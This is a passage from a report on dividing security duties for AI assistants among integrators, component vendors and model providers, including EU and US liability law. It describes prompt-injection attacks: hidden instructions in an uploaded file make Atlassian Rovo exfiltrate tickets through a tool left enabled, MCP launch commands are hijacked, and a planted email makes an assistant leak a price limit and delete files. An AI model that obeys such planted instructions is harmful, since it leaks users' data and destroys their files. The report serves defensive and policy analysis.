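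### An allocation for the staff assistant

To turn these roles into a working plan, the company needs to know who can change each control, who can check it and who is accountable for it. It also needs certain facts from its suppliers. The following allocation assumes that the company runs the orchestrator and chat window, and buys the search engine, classifier, dialogue model and some tools.

| Control | Who can act | Who can verify | What the other party must disclose |
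|---|---|---|---|
| Permission filtering | The company, using filters in the search engine | The company, with test accounts that lack access | Search vendor: every route by which text leaves the index, and how long a withdrawn permission takes to apply |
| Classification of retrieved text | The company, whose orchestrator selects the text to check | The company, by comparing the passages it sends to the classifier with those in the prompt | Classifier vendor: the kinds of text it tested, the input limit and the reply to longer text |
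| Thresholds | The company, which knows what a false alarm costs | The company, on a sample of its own mail | Classifier vendor: catch and false-alarm rates at several thresholds |
| Resistance to planted instructions | The model provider, through training | The provider for the model, the company for the whole assistant | Model provider: test results without added safeguards, and how to label outside text |
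| Output rendering | The company, which runs the chat window | The company, by planting a harmless image address | Vendors of display software: which markup triggers a request without a click |
| Outbound access | The company on its own network, the vendor on servers it runs | The company by test, the vendor by inspecting its network rules | Tool vendor: every tool that can contact outside servers, and which of them each setting removes |
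| Logging | The company for prompts and actions, each vendor for its own servers | The company, by reconstructing a test incident | Vendors: what they record, how long they keep it and who can obtain it |
| Retesting | Each supplier for its component, the company for the assistant | The company, or independent testers | Suppliers: what changed and when, and which version answered each call |

The company can act on seven of the eight controls, but it needs information from a supplier for all of them. The table therefore supports giving the integrator most of the work, provided suppliers help.

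Integrators and vendors have to share information with each other. If the company does not tell the classifier's vendor that it is using the classifier to check business mail, the vendor cannot warn it that the classifier was trained only on chat messages. A vendor that learns of the new use can test for it, restrict it in the contract or say that it has no test results for that use.

However, a supplier's statement does not prove that a control works. Microsoft stated in its documentation that Copilot's code sandbox blocked outgoing traffic, but the ReLeak researchers got data out of it. Where the table allows it, the company should test a supplier's statement as well as file it.

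For a finished assistant, the vendor takes over most of the second column. CoSAI assigns the application's design, safety systems, plugins and orchestration to the provider, and configuration, business rules and data classification to the customer. The customer can still run tests from outside, but it is less able to check the vendor's work because it may be unable to see which passages were in the prompt or which tools the assistant called.

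### The Rovo setting that left a tool in place

PromptArmor's August 2026 report *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack that tests this division. An employee uploads a file from the internet to Rovo, Atlassian's assistant, and asks for help organising her Jira tickets. Hidden instructions in the file make Rovo collect tickets and Confluence documents, add their contents to an attacker's web address and open that address. Rovo does this without asking for her approval. If she reopens the chat later, she sees only ordinary suggestions about her tickets.

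The attack worked even when an administrator had turned off web search for the whole organisation, because the setting did not remove Rovo's separate tool for opening search results. An administrator could reasonably have assumed that turning off web search would stop Rovo from contacting outside websites.

Atlassian could argue that the customer supplied the hostile file. It made a similar argument about RovoBlast, which it compared to phishing. CoSAI's table partly supports this argument because it makes the customer responsible for user input. But it makes the developer of a finished product responsible for retrieved documents, and an uploaded file could count as either.

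But that argument concerns only how the instructions got in. The tool that sent the data out was part of Rovo, and CoSAI assigns plugins and orchestration in such a product to the provider. The customer was responsible for configuration, and the administrator had chosen the safer option. Microsoft's scheme, applied to Atlassian, leads to the same answer. A provider may let customers configure a control, but only the provider can make the setting work.

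The ETSI standard requires threat modelling to cover the risks that arise when someone adds or changes a setting. This requirement might have prevented the fault, because a reviewer who listed Rovo's tools with web search turned off would have found one that could still open any address.

The schemes therefore make it fairly clear who is responsible for the fault, but they didn't get it fixed. PromptArmor reported the fault to Atlassian on 23 May and received a case number and thanks. It says it followed up several times over more than two months, heard nothing further and published while Rovo was still vulnerable. This account comes only from PromptArmor, which sells assessments of AI vendors. None of the schemes sets a deadline for answering such a report, and CoSAI explicitly leaves enforcement and remedies to contracts, regulation and company policy.

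A customer can test this kind of setting the same way as a sandbox, by turning web search off and asking the assistant to open a harmless page on a server the customer controls.

### The dispute over the Model Context Protocol

Responsibility is harder to assign when the builder publishes a general tool and thousands of others build on it. For example, Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to link models to other software. A product that uses a tool through MCP is a client, and the program that offers the tool is a server. When both run on the same computer, the client starts the server with a launch command from the client's settings, and the two exchange messages over standard input and output, a method called STDIO.

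The product's developer is meant to fix the launch command in advance. In 2026, the company OX Security found products in which text from users or outsiders could reach that command, letting an attacker choose which program the computer ran. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* lists affected products from ten suppliers and attributes the problem to an architectural decision in Anthropic's official software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries developers use to build on MCP.

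OX faults the designers because the SDKs turn a setting directly into a running program without checking it. OX says that it repeatedly recommended fixing this at the source and that Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour "expected". OX proposed that the SDKs run only commands from an approved list or from a manifest, a file that declares them in advance. SecurityWeek reports further proposals, including a sandbox in the protocol and a "dangerous mode" that developers would have to turn on.

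OX's researchers also doubted that tens of thousands of developers would find and fix the problem on their own. "Developers are not security engineers," they said, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*.

According to ITPro, Anthropic told OX that it did not consider this a valid vulnerability because the attack requires a file change that the user can approve or deny. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO and to emphasise that developers are responsible for securing their code. OX reports that Anthropic regards the STDIO design as a secure default and believes developers should clean the input.

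Penligent, another security vendor, makes a good technical argument for this side. A client has to start a program to communicate with a local server, so STDIO is not a vulnerability by itself. A web form that lets strangers choose which program runs would be dangerous with any library. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that STDIO is not a sandbox and that whoever runs servers with reduced privileges must enforce the isolation. But that passage concerns attacks between a client and its server, so it doesn't fully answer OX, which also considers third-party attackers.

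Anthropic's point about user approval fits the programming tools better than the web products. OX considers five programming tools vulnerable, and the attack needed some action by the user in all of them except Windsurf. But at least four of the ten entries in OX's table describe web products that an outsider could attack without logging in, so no user had a chance to refuse. The developers of those products may well be at fault, but not for the reason Anthropic gave.

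OX's evidence also weakens its claim that an approved list in the SDKs would instantly protect every product built on them. Upsonic, a product in OX's table, already had such a list, and the researchers got around it by changing the arguments of a permitted program. A list of program names is not enough if their arguments can make those programs run something else. The explicit opt-in looks more useful because it leaves the function available and makes a risky choice visible to anyone who reviews the code.

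OX also reports more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The download count measures how widely developers use the software, not how many products let outside text reach a launch command. OX sells tools that detect this pattern, so it benefits from a large estimate, but it also demonstrated the problem on six live production platforms.

The SDK's interface contract assumes that the launch command comes from a trusted source, but some products never guaranteed that it did. The product's developer has to provide that guarantee, because no one else knows where the command comes from. Only the SDK's builder can put a warning or a barrier in front of every developer at once. The two sides disagree about which duty comes first, but both duties apply.

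### Faults that no vulnerability record covers

Companies usually learn about faults in their components from public records. A CVE number identifies one vulnerability, normally in a named product, and security teams check these numbers against a list of the software they run. This works well for a bug in one component but less well for a fault in how two components interact.

OX's table lists vulnerabilities for individual products built on MCP but none for the protocol itself. It marks three of the ten vulnerabilities as patched, while SecurityWeek reports that more than ten serious ones have been patched, so readers may struggle to tell which products are safe. The table also gives two different products the same CVE number.

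Suppose the staff assistant's orchestrator uses an MCP SDK and makes the same mistake as those products. Both components are on the company's software list, but a scan for known vulnerabilities would find nothing, because the SDK has no identifier for this behaviour and no outside researcher has examined the orchestrator.

Under the protocol's policy, maintainers who receive a report check whether the problem affects the other official SDKs, so that they can publish fixes together, and they involve the specification's maintainers if the defect is in the specification. The policy also lists intentional behaviours that do not count as vulnerabilities. This saves maintainers from repeatedly answering the same invalid reports, but a listed behaviour will not get an identifier even if many products misuse it.

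Bug bounties, which pay researchers for reporting faults, can leave a similar gap. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* for its example servers says that they are educational, not ready for production, and not eligible for bounties. This is reasonable for examples, but developers may copy the code into products, and a researcher who finds a fault in the original then has less reason to report it there, where one repair would help everyone.

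Responsibility for fixing a flaw is clearer when one company controls both of the connected components. Microsoft owned both Copilot and the Teams service used in the EchoLeak attack, so it could assign a single vulnerability identifier and make the repair itself. If another company had owned Teams, each company might have said that its own product worked as documented.

The company can close the gap for the staff assistant by keeping its own register of security flaws at the junctions between components. Each entry would name the components on both sides of the junction, the security property that failed, who is responsible for the repair and when it is due. The company would be responsible for every entry until a supplier accepted it in writing. ETSI requires both developers and operators to publish a policy for receiving vulnerability reports. The company's policy could accept reports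 about the assembled assistant even when the reporter cannot identify a faulty component.

### Safe defaults and the integrator's duty

The argument for safe defaults is largely about numbers. Suppose 1,000 integrators use a component with a dangerous default, and each needs ten hours to find and correct it. They spend 10,000 hours in total, and if 95% succeed, 50 products remain exposed. If the builder changes the default in 500 hours, and 100 integrators who need the old behaviour spend 20 hours each restoring it, the total is

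500 + 100 × 20 = 2,500 hours

These figures are invented, but the comparison will usually favour the builder when most integrators want the same safe behaviour. It can reverse when most integrators need the dangerous function, because nearly all of them will then turn the protection off, some without reading why it was there.

Safe defaults also cannot account for facts that only the integrator knows, such as who belongs to the renewal group or how much damage a missed attack would do. An integrator who assumes that a safe component makes the whole system safe repeats the error that McCullough exposed with two connected systems.

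A workable division is to hold the builder responsible for its defaults and for describing each setting accurately, and the integrator responsible for any changes to those defaults and for each new connection. Under this rule, Atlassian is responsible for the Rovo fault, because the customer chose the safer setting and it did less than its name suggested. In the MCP dispute, a developer who lets strangers supply a launch command is at fault, but the SDK's builder is still responsible for making that danger hard to miss. An option that developers must switch on does this better than a sentence in a security policy.

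The rule works only if the builder has been specific. If the builder does not document whether a setting removes a tool, the parties will argue afterwards about what the customer should have assumed.

### Terms that connect the two sides

A contract can turn these expectations into duties with deadlines. The ETSI standard already covers the main subjects, but it recommends rather than requires some of what an integrator most needs.

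| Term | What the ETSI standard asks of the builder | Status | What the company could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated limits | Documentation of scope, limitations, guardrails and possible failures | Recommended | The classifier's longest input, its reply to longer text, and the tools that each setting removes |
| Change notices | Notice of security updates | Required | 15 working days' notice of any other change to a model, classifier or default |
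| Test access | Support for the operator's tests before deployment | Required | Permission to send hostile test prompts, and a separate copy on which to do so |
| Preview of changes | Early access and versioned interfaces | Recommended | The old version stays available until the company has finished retesting |
| Incident reporting | Support for users during and after an incident | Recommended | Notice within two days, the relevant logs and a named contact |

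Stated limits matter most before the purchase. A company that learns that a classifier reads only 512 tokens can split its passages or choose another product. Writing such a limit into the contract is better than relying on a web page, which the vendor can edit. ETSI requires a builder to tell operators about threats it cannot resolve. For a dialogue model, that should include its remaining susceptibility to planted instructions.

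The notice period for a new model should be at least as long as a retest takes. If the company needs ten working days to run its attacks and investigate the failures, and the supplier gives only five days' notice, employees will be using the model before the tests are finished. Urgent security repairs need an exception, since a supplier shouldn't leave a known hole open until a notice period ends. The supplier could install those repairs at once and describe the change the same day.

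Permission to test is easy to overlook. A supplier can't tell from hostile prompts whether they come from an attacker or a customer's tester, so if it suspends accounts for abuse, it could cut off the assistant mid-test. ETSI requires operators to test before deployment with the developer's support, and recommends using independent testers and sharing the developer's own test results. The contract can name the test accounts in advance and state whether the customer may publish its findings.

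Incident terms should cover suspected faults as well as confirmed thefts. If a researcher tells the builder that a setting does not work, the operator would want to know before the repair is ready, so that it can disconnect the affected data in the meantime. Because a warning to thousands of customers may also reach an attacker, the builder could name only the setting and a temporary precaution, without describing the attack. ETSI says that parties should agree the support process in contracts with end-users, but it has no equivalent provision for contracts between builders and operators, so the operator has to ask for one.

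Many companies are too small to negotiate any of this with a large supplier, but they can ask for evidence that vendors already prepare. CoSAI suggests asking model providers for model documentation and attack-test results, and platform providers for audit reports, penetration test summaries and committed response times. Vendors can also complete the Cloud Security Alliance's questionnaire and submit their answers to its public registry, though these answers are self-assessments. Most of this evidence covers only one supplier's product, so a company still has to ask what happens when that product's output reaches the next component.

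Free software often comes with no contract beyond a licence, so its users may have no promise of notice or support. ETSI accepts that some of its provisions for developers apply less well to open-source models. It requires operators who choose a poorly documented or poorly secured component to record why, assess the risk and add controls. For the staff assistant, that could mean pinning the version of an MCP library, reading its list of intentional behaviours before each upgrade, and running local servers in a sandbox the company has tested.

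## How the law assigns responsibility along the supply chain

A contract between an integrator and its suppliers does not help outsiders harmed by the product, because they never signed it. Three European Union laws fill part of this gap. The AI Act covers the design of AI systems and what suppliers must tell integrators, the Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of hardware and software on sale, and the Product Liability Directive covers compensation for people harmed by defective products.

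Suppose the company starts selling its staff assistant to other employers in January 2028, under its own name, as a program they install. It still buys the classifier, the search engine and the dialogue model. An attacker plants text in an email to an employee of one customer. When she asks the assistant about her deliveries, the search engine correctly returns the email, and the planted text makes the assistant send her employer's price limit to the attacker and delete a folder of her family photographs. Her employer loses €30,000 in a negotiation, and she pays €2,000 to recover the photographs.

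All three components met their specifications. The classifier's vendor had promised to check only typed messages, and the model's provider had disclosed that planted instructions occasionally work. The fault was in the company's orchestrator, which put unchecked mail in the prompt and let the model delete files without approval.

### Duties on the assembled system under the AI Act

The AI Act places most duties on the provider. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, the provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The company is therefore the assistant's provider, even though other firms made the main components.

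The strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* lists employment, education and critical infrastructure among the high-risk areas. An assistant that answers questions about deliveries is probably not high-risk, but one that ranks staff for promotion probably is. Dividing the ranking among several components may not avoid the rules, because the European Commission's draft guidelines also cover interconnected systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

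The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. These systems must also be as resilient as possible to faults that arise within them or from their interaction with people and other systems. The article lists several kinds of attack, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. It does not list indirect prompt injection, but its general wording seems broad enough to include it.

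These duties concern the whole system, so the provider could not satisfy them by showing that each component met its specification. If the assistant in the example were high-risk, the company would have to explain why nothing checked the mail. The article requires measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", which leaves room to argue about how many successful attacks are acceptable, and no court has decided this.

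### When an integrator takes over someone else's system

Article 25 covers companies that start with a finished AI system. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes the 2026 amendments, lists three ways in which such a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- It substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk.
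- It changes the intended purpose of another AI system so that the system becomes high-risk.

If a customer adapted the assistant to rank its staff, for example, the customer would become the provider of that version. The company would stop being its provider but would have to cooperate by supplying technical documentation, describing known limitations and failure modes, and giving the customer targeted access for testing.

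The company can avoid this duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that its assistant must not be changed into a high-risk system. A customer who ignored that restriction would have a provider's obligations but no right under this paragraph to the information needed to meet them.

Another paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each supplier of an AI model, tool, service or component used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that this requirement applies to suppliers of inputs as well as operators of high-risk systems. Its wording does not exempt a supplier that forbids high-risk use, so it remains unclear how the two paragraphs interact.

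*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also made breaches of these duties punishable under the Act by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

A written agreement might not have prevented the fault in the example. The vendor could have complied by stating that it had tested the classifier only on typed messages. That would have warned the company to look for another way to check mail, but the company would still have had to act on the warning.

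Suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence do not need a written agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission's *Recital 89* encourages, but does not require, them to provide documentation such as model cards. An integrator that chooses a free classifier may therefore have to find its limits by testing. Some free classifiers are adapted from general-purpose models, and nobody has settled when such a classifier still counts as a general-purpose model.

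### What model providers must tell integrators

Article 53 applies to general-purpose models even when the product built on them is not high-risk, so it covers the dialogue model in the example. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the model's provider to give integrators enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations well. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12* reproduces the minimum contents of this information, which include the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system that can use it, its acceptable use policies, how it interacts with outside software and the maximum size of its inputs.

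These items would help an integrator describe a junction, but the minimum list does not include the results of attack tests. The provider must record its testing process and evaluation results in a separate file and give it to the authorities on request. An integrator could argue that it cannot understand a model's limitations without knowing how often planted instructions work, but the article does not expressly require the provider to share those results with it.

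Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties if they publish the weights, architecture and usage information, unless the model poses systemic risk. Sellers of search engines and specialised classifiers have no duties under Article 53, because their products are not general-purpose models.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that an integrator can fine-tune a model without legally creating a new one. Neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines specify who must then ensure that the modification complies. If the company trained its dialogue model further on business mail, the original provider's documentation might no longer describe how the model responds to planted text.

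### Dates after the 2026 Omnibus

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, including Articles 15 and 25. As Steptoe explains, it did not postpone duties that already applied, such as those for general-purpose models.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act, Article 53 |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties |
| 9 December 2026 | Deadline for national laws under the Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after this date |
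| 2 December 2027 | AI Act, Articles 15 and 25, for listed high-risk uses such as employment |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act, main duties, including due diligence on components |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act, Articles 15 and 25, for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

High-risk systems already on the market or in service before the AI Act's new duties start to apply to them are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private employer that put a high-risk assistant into service in November 2027 and later connected it to outside mail would have to decide whether the change was significant. Repairing a junction between components could raise the same question, which might discourage some useful repairs. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under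 the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the value chain and on substantial modification.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, applies to most "products with digital elements" on the EU market, including software sold separately as a component. It applies whether or not an AI system is high-risk, unlike the AI Act's cybersecurity article, which covers only high-risk systems. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the company is the manufacturer of the assistant it sells, and the vendors are the manufacturers of any components they sell as software. A component that a vendor offers only as an online service may fall outside the Act.

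Article 13 requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence so that third-party components, including free and open-source ones, do not compromise the security of the finished product. The Act's recitals suggest checking a component's update history, looking it up in vulnerability databases and running further security tests. In the example, the first two checks would find nothing, because no component has a known vulnerability. But the manufacturer must also assess the risks of the whole product and design it accordingly. That assessment should cover what happens when outside mail enters the prompt.

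Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. The reports go to a national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also inform affected users. These duties apply to products already on sale as well as new ones.

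A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration alone does not meet that definition. If a case like EchoLeak came up now, with no evidence of real attacks, the manufacturer would have to fix the vulnerability but would not have to report it under this rule.

In the example there was a real attack, so the company has to report it. The component vendors probably do not, because the vulnerability is in the way the assistant combines their products. If the customer had bought the components separately and connected them for its own staff, it might not be a manufacturer under the Act, since it would not be supplying a product to anyone else, and possibly nobody would have to report the fault. Public vulnerability records have a similar gap.

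Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. This avoids a second assessment but makes the first more important, because a junction between components that the manufacturer overlooked might not get another review.

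### Compensation for defective software

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. Under the new directive, an injured person must prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that software now counts as a product, including software that runs as an online service. Free software developed outside a commercial activity does not count, but a manufacturer that puts it in a commercial product may still be liable for the result.

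Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a business selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. The employee can therefore claim the €2,000 she spent recovering her photographs. Her employer cannot use the directive to recover its €30,000 and must rely on its contract or other national law.

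A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) lists cybersecurity and the risks of interconnection among the factors that courts must consider. Meeting a supplier's own specification is therefore not a complete defence. The employee could argue that an assistant that deletes private files because of a stranger's email is less safe than she was entitled to expect. The company might reply that nobody knows how to prevent every such attack, but it could have made the assistant get approval before deleting files. The attacker's involvement would not reduce the company's liability to her.

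The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Once the employee has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the company fails to comply. Without disclosure, she has no way to find out which passages were in the prompt. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) advises businesses to review how they keep such records.

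### Who pays when every component met its specification

A component's maker can also be liable if its component was defective and made the finished product defective. In the example, the classifier's vendor could argue that a classifier for typed messages was not defective just because the company failed to check mail. Even if a court disagreed, the vendor could escape liability by proving that the assistant's defect came from the company's design or instructions. This second defence fits a junction fault well, so the company is the most likely to pay.

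The defence is weaker if the vendor advertised the classifier as protection for a whole assistant. A court might then find that people were entitled to expect more than was set out in the technical specification. No court has decided how the directive applies to such a case.

When several businesses are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. Suppose the court finds both the company and the classifier's vendor liable, and the company pays the employee €2,000. If national law assigns 60% of the responsibility to the vendor, the company can recover €1,200 from it. The company loses this right if the vendor was a micro or small enterprise when it placed the software on the market and the two had agreed to waive recourse. Such an agreement cannot reduce what the employee receives.

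| Party | Must act beforehand | Must report the attack | May have to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company selling the assistant | Yes, assess the whole product and exercise due diligence on components | Yes, with a warning within 24 hours | The employee's €2,000, and the employer's loss if their contract or national law allows it |
| Classifier vendor | Secure its own product, if the Cyber Resilience Act covers it | Probably not | Part or all of the €2,000, if a court finds the classifier defective and rejects its defences |
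| Search vendor | Same as the classifier vendor | Probably not | Unlikely, because the search worked as intended |
| Model provider | Give the company the information required by Article 53, unless exempt | Probably not | Part or all of the €2,000, if a court finds the model defective and rejects its defences |
| The customer | Follow its contract and data protection law | Possibly, to the data protection authority, if the attack breached personal data | Depends on employment and other national law |

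If the assistant were high-risk, Article 15 would also apply to the company, which would need written agreements with its suppliers. If the company used the assistant only for its own staff, the Cyber Resilience Act would probably not treat it as a manufacturer. The directive, however, treats businesses that develop products for their own use as manufacturers, so an employee could still claim against the company.

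### National laws and the unfinished debate over AI liability

EU countries must turn the Product Liability Directive into national law, because a directive does not by itself let one private party sue another. Progress was uneven shortly before the deadline. In October, The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) described Germany as well advanced and Spain as at an early stage. On 4 December, five days before the deadline, Matheson reported that the Irish government expected to meet it but had not published a draft law.

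The EU also planned a separate AI Liability Directive, but the Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI value chain. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that lawmakers were divided over reviving such rules.

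Italy has gone further on its own. According to Mondaq, a decree in force since 30 September 2026 gives people harmed by AI systems access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and the right to sue the liability insurer directly. The United Kingdom is not bound by the directive, but its Law Commission proposed in October that strict product liability should cover software and AI. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027.

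### The United States

The United States has no general federal law like these three. Contract law would decide most of the dispute over the employer's €30,000, and software contracts often exclude or cap liability for such losses. In a recent example reported by ActuIA, JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent. Many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so an employer that accepted a low cap might recover little.

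The employee could sue for negligence or under state product liability law, though courts have not agreed on when software is a product. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a component supplier is liable if its component is defective, or if it substantially participates in integrating the component and the integration makes the finished product defective. A vendor that merely sold the classifier would have a good defence, but the defence would be weaker if the vendor's engineers had helped decide which text the orchestrator sent to the classifier. This rule could make suppliers reluctant to help integrators, whereas the AI Act requires suppliers to high-risk systems to agree on what help they will give.

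In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her son's death, arguing that Google was liable as a component manufacturer for its part in the technology behind the Character.AI chatbot. A federal court in Florida allowed that claim to proceed in May 2025. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case will not produce a final ruling on when a model supplier is liable for another company's product.

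Two California laws took effect that same month. The first prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that someone else was at fault, so the classifier's vendor could blame the company's orchestrator. The second requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety information and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those incidents involve much more serious dangers than deleted photographs, and the law does not require developers to prepare documentation for integrators, as Article 53 does.

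Consumer protection law can apply to a supplier that exaggerates what its component does. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which advertised a classifier for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency alleged that the classifier had been developed for academic writing and was only 53% accurate on general text. A vendor could face a similar complaint if it trained a detector on chat messages and sold it as reliable protection for business email. If the vendor accurately described the detector's limits, an integrator would find it harder to blame the vendor for unchecked email.
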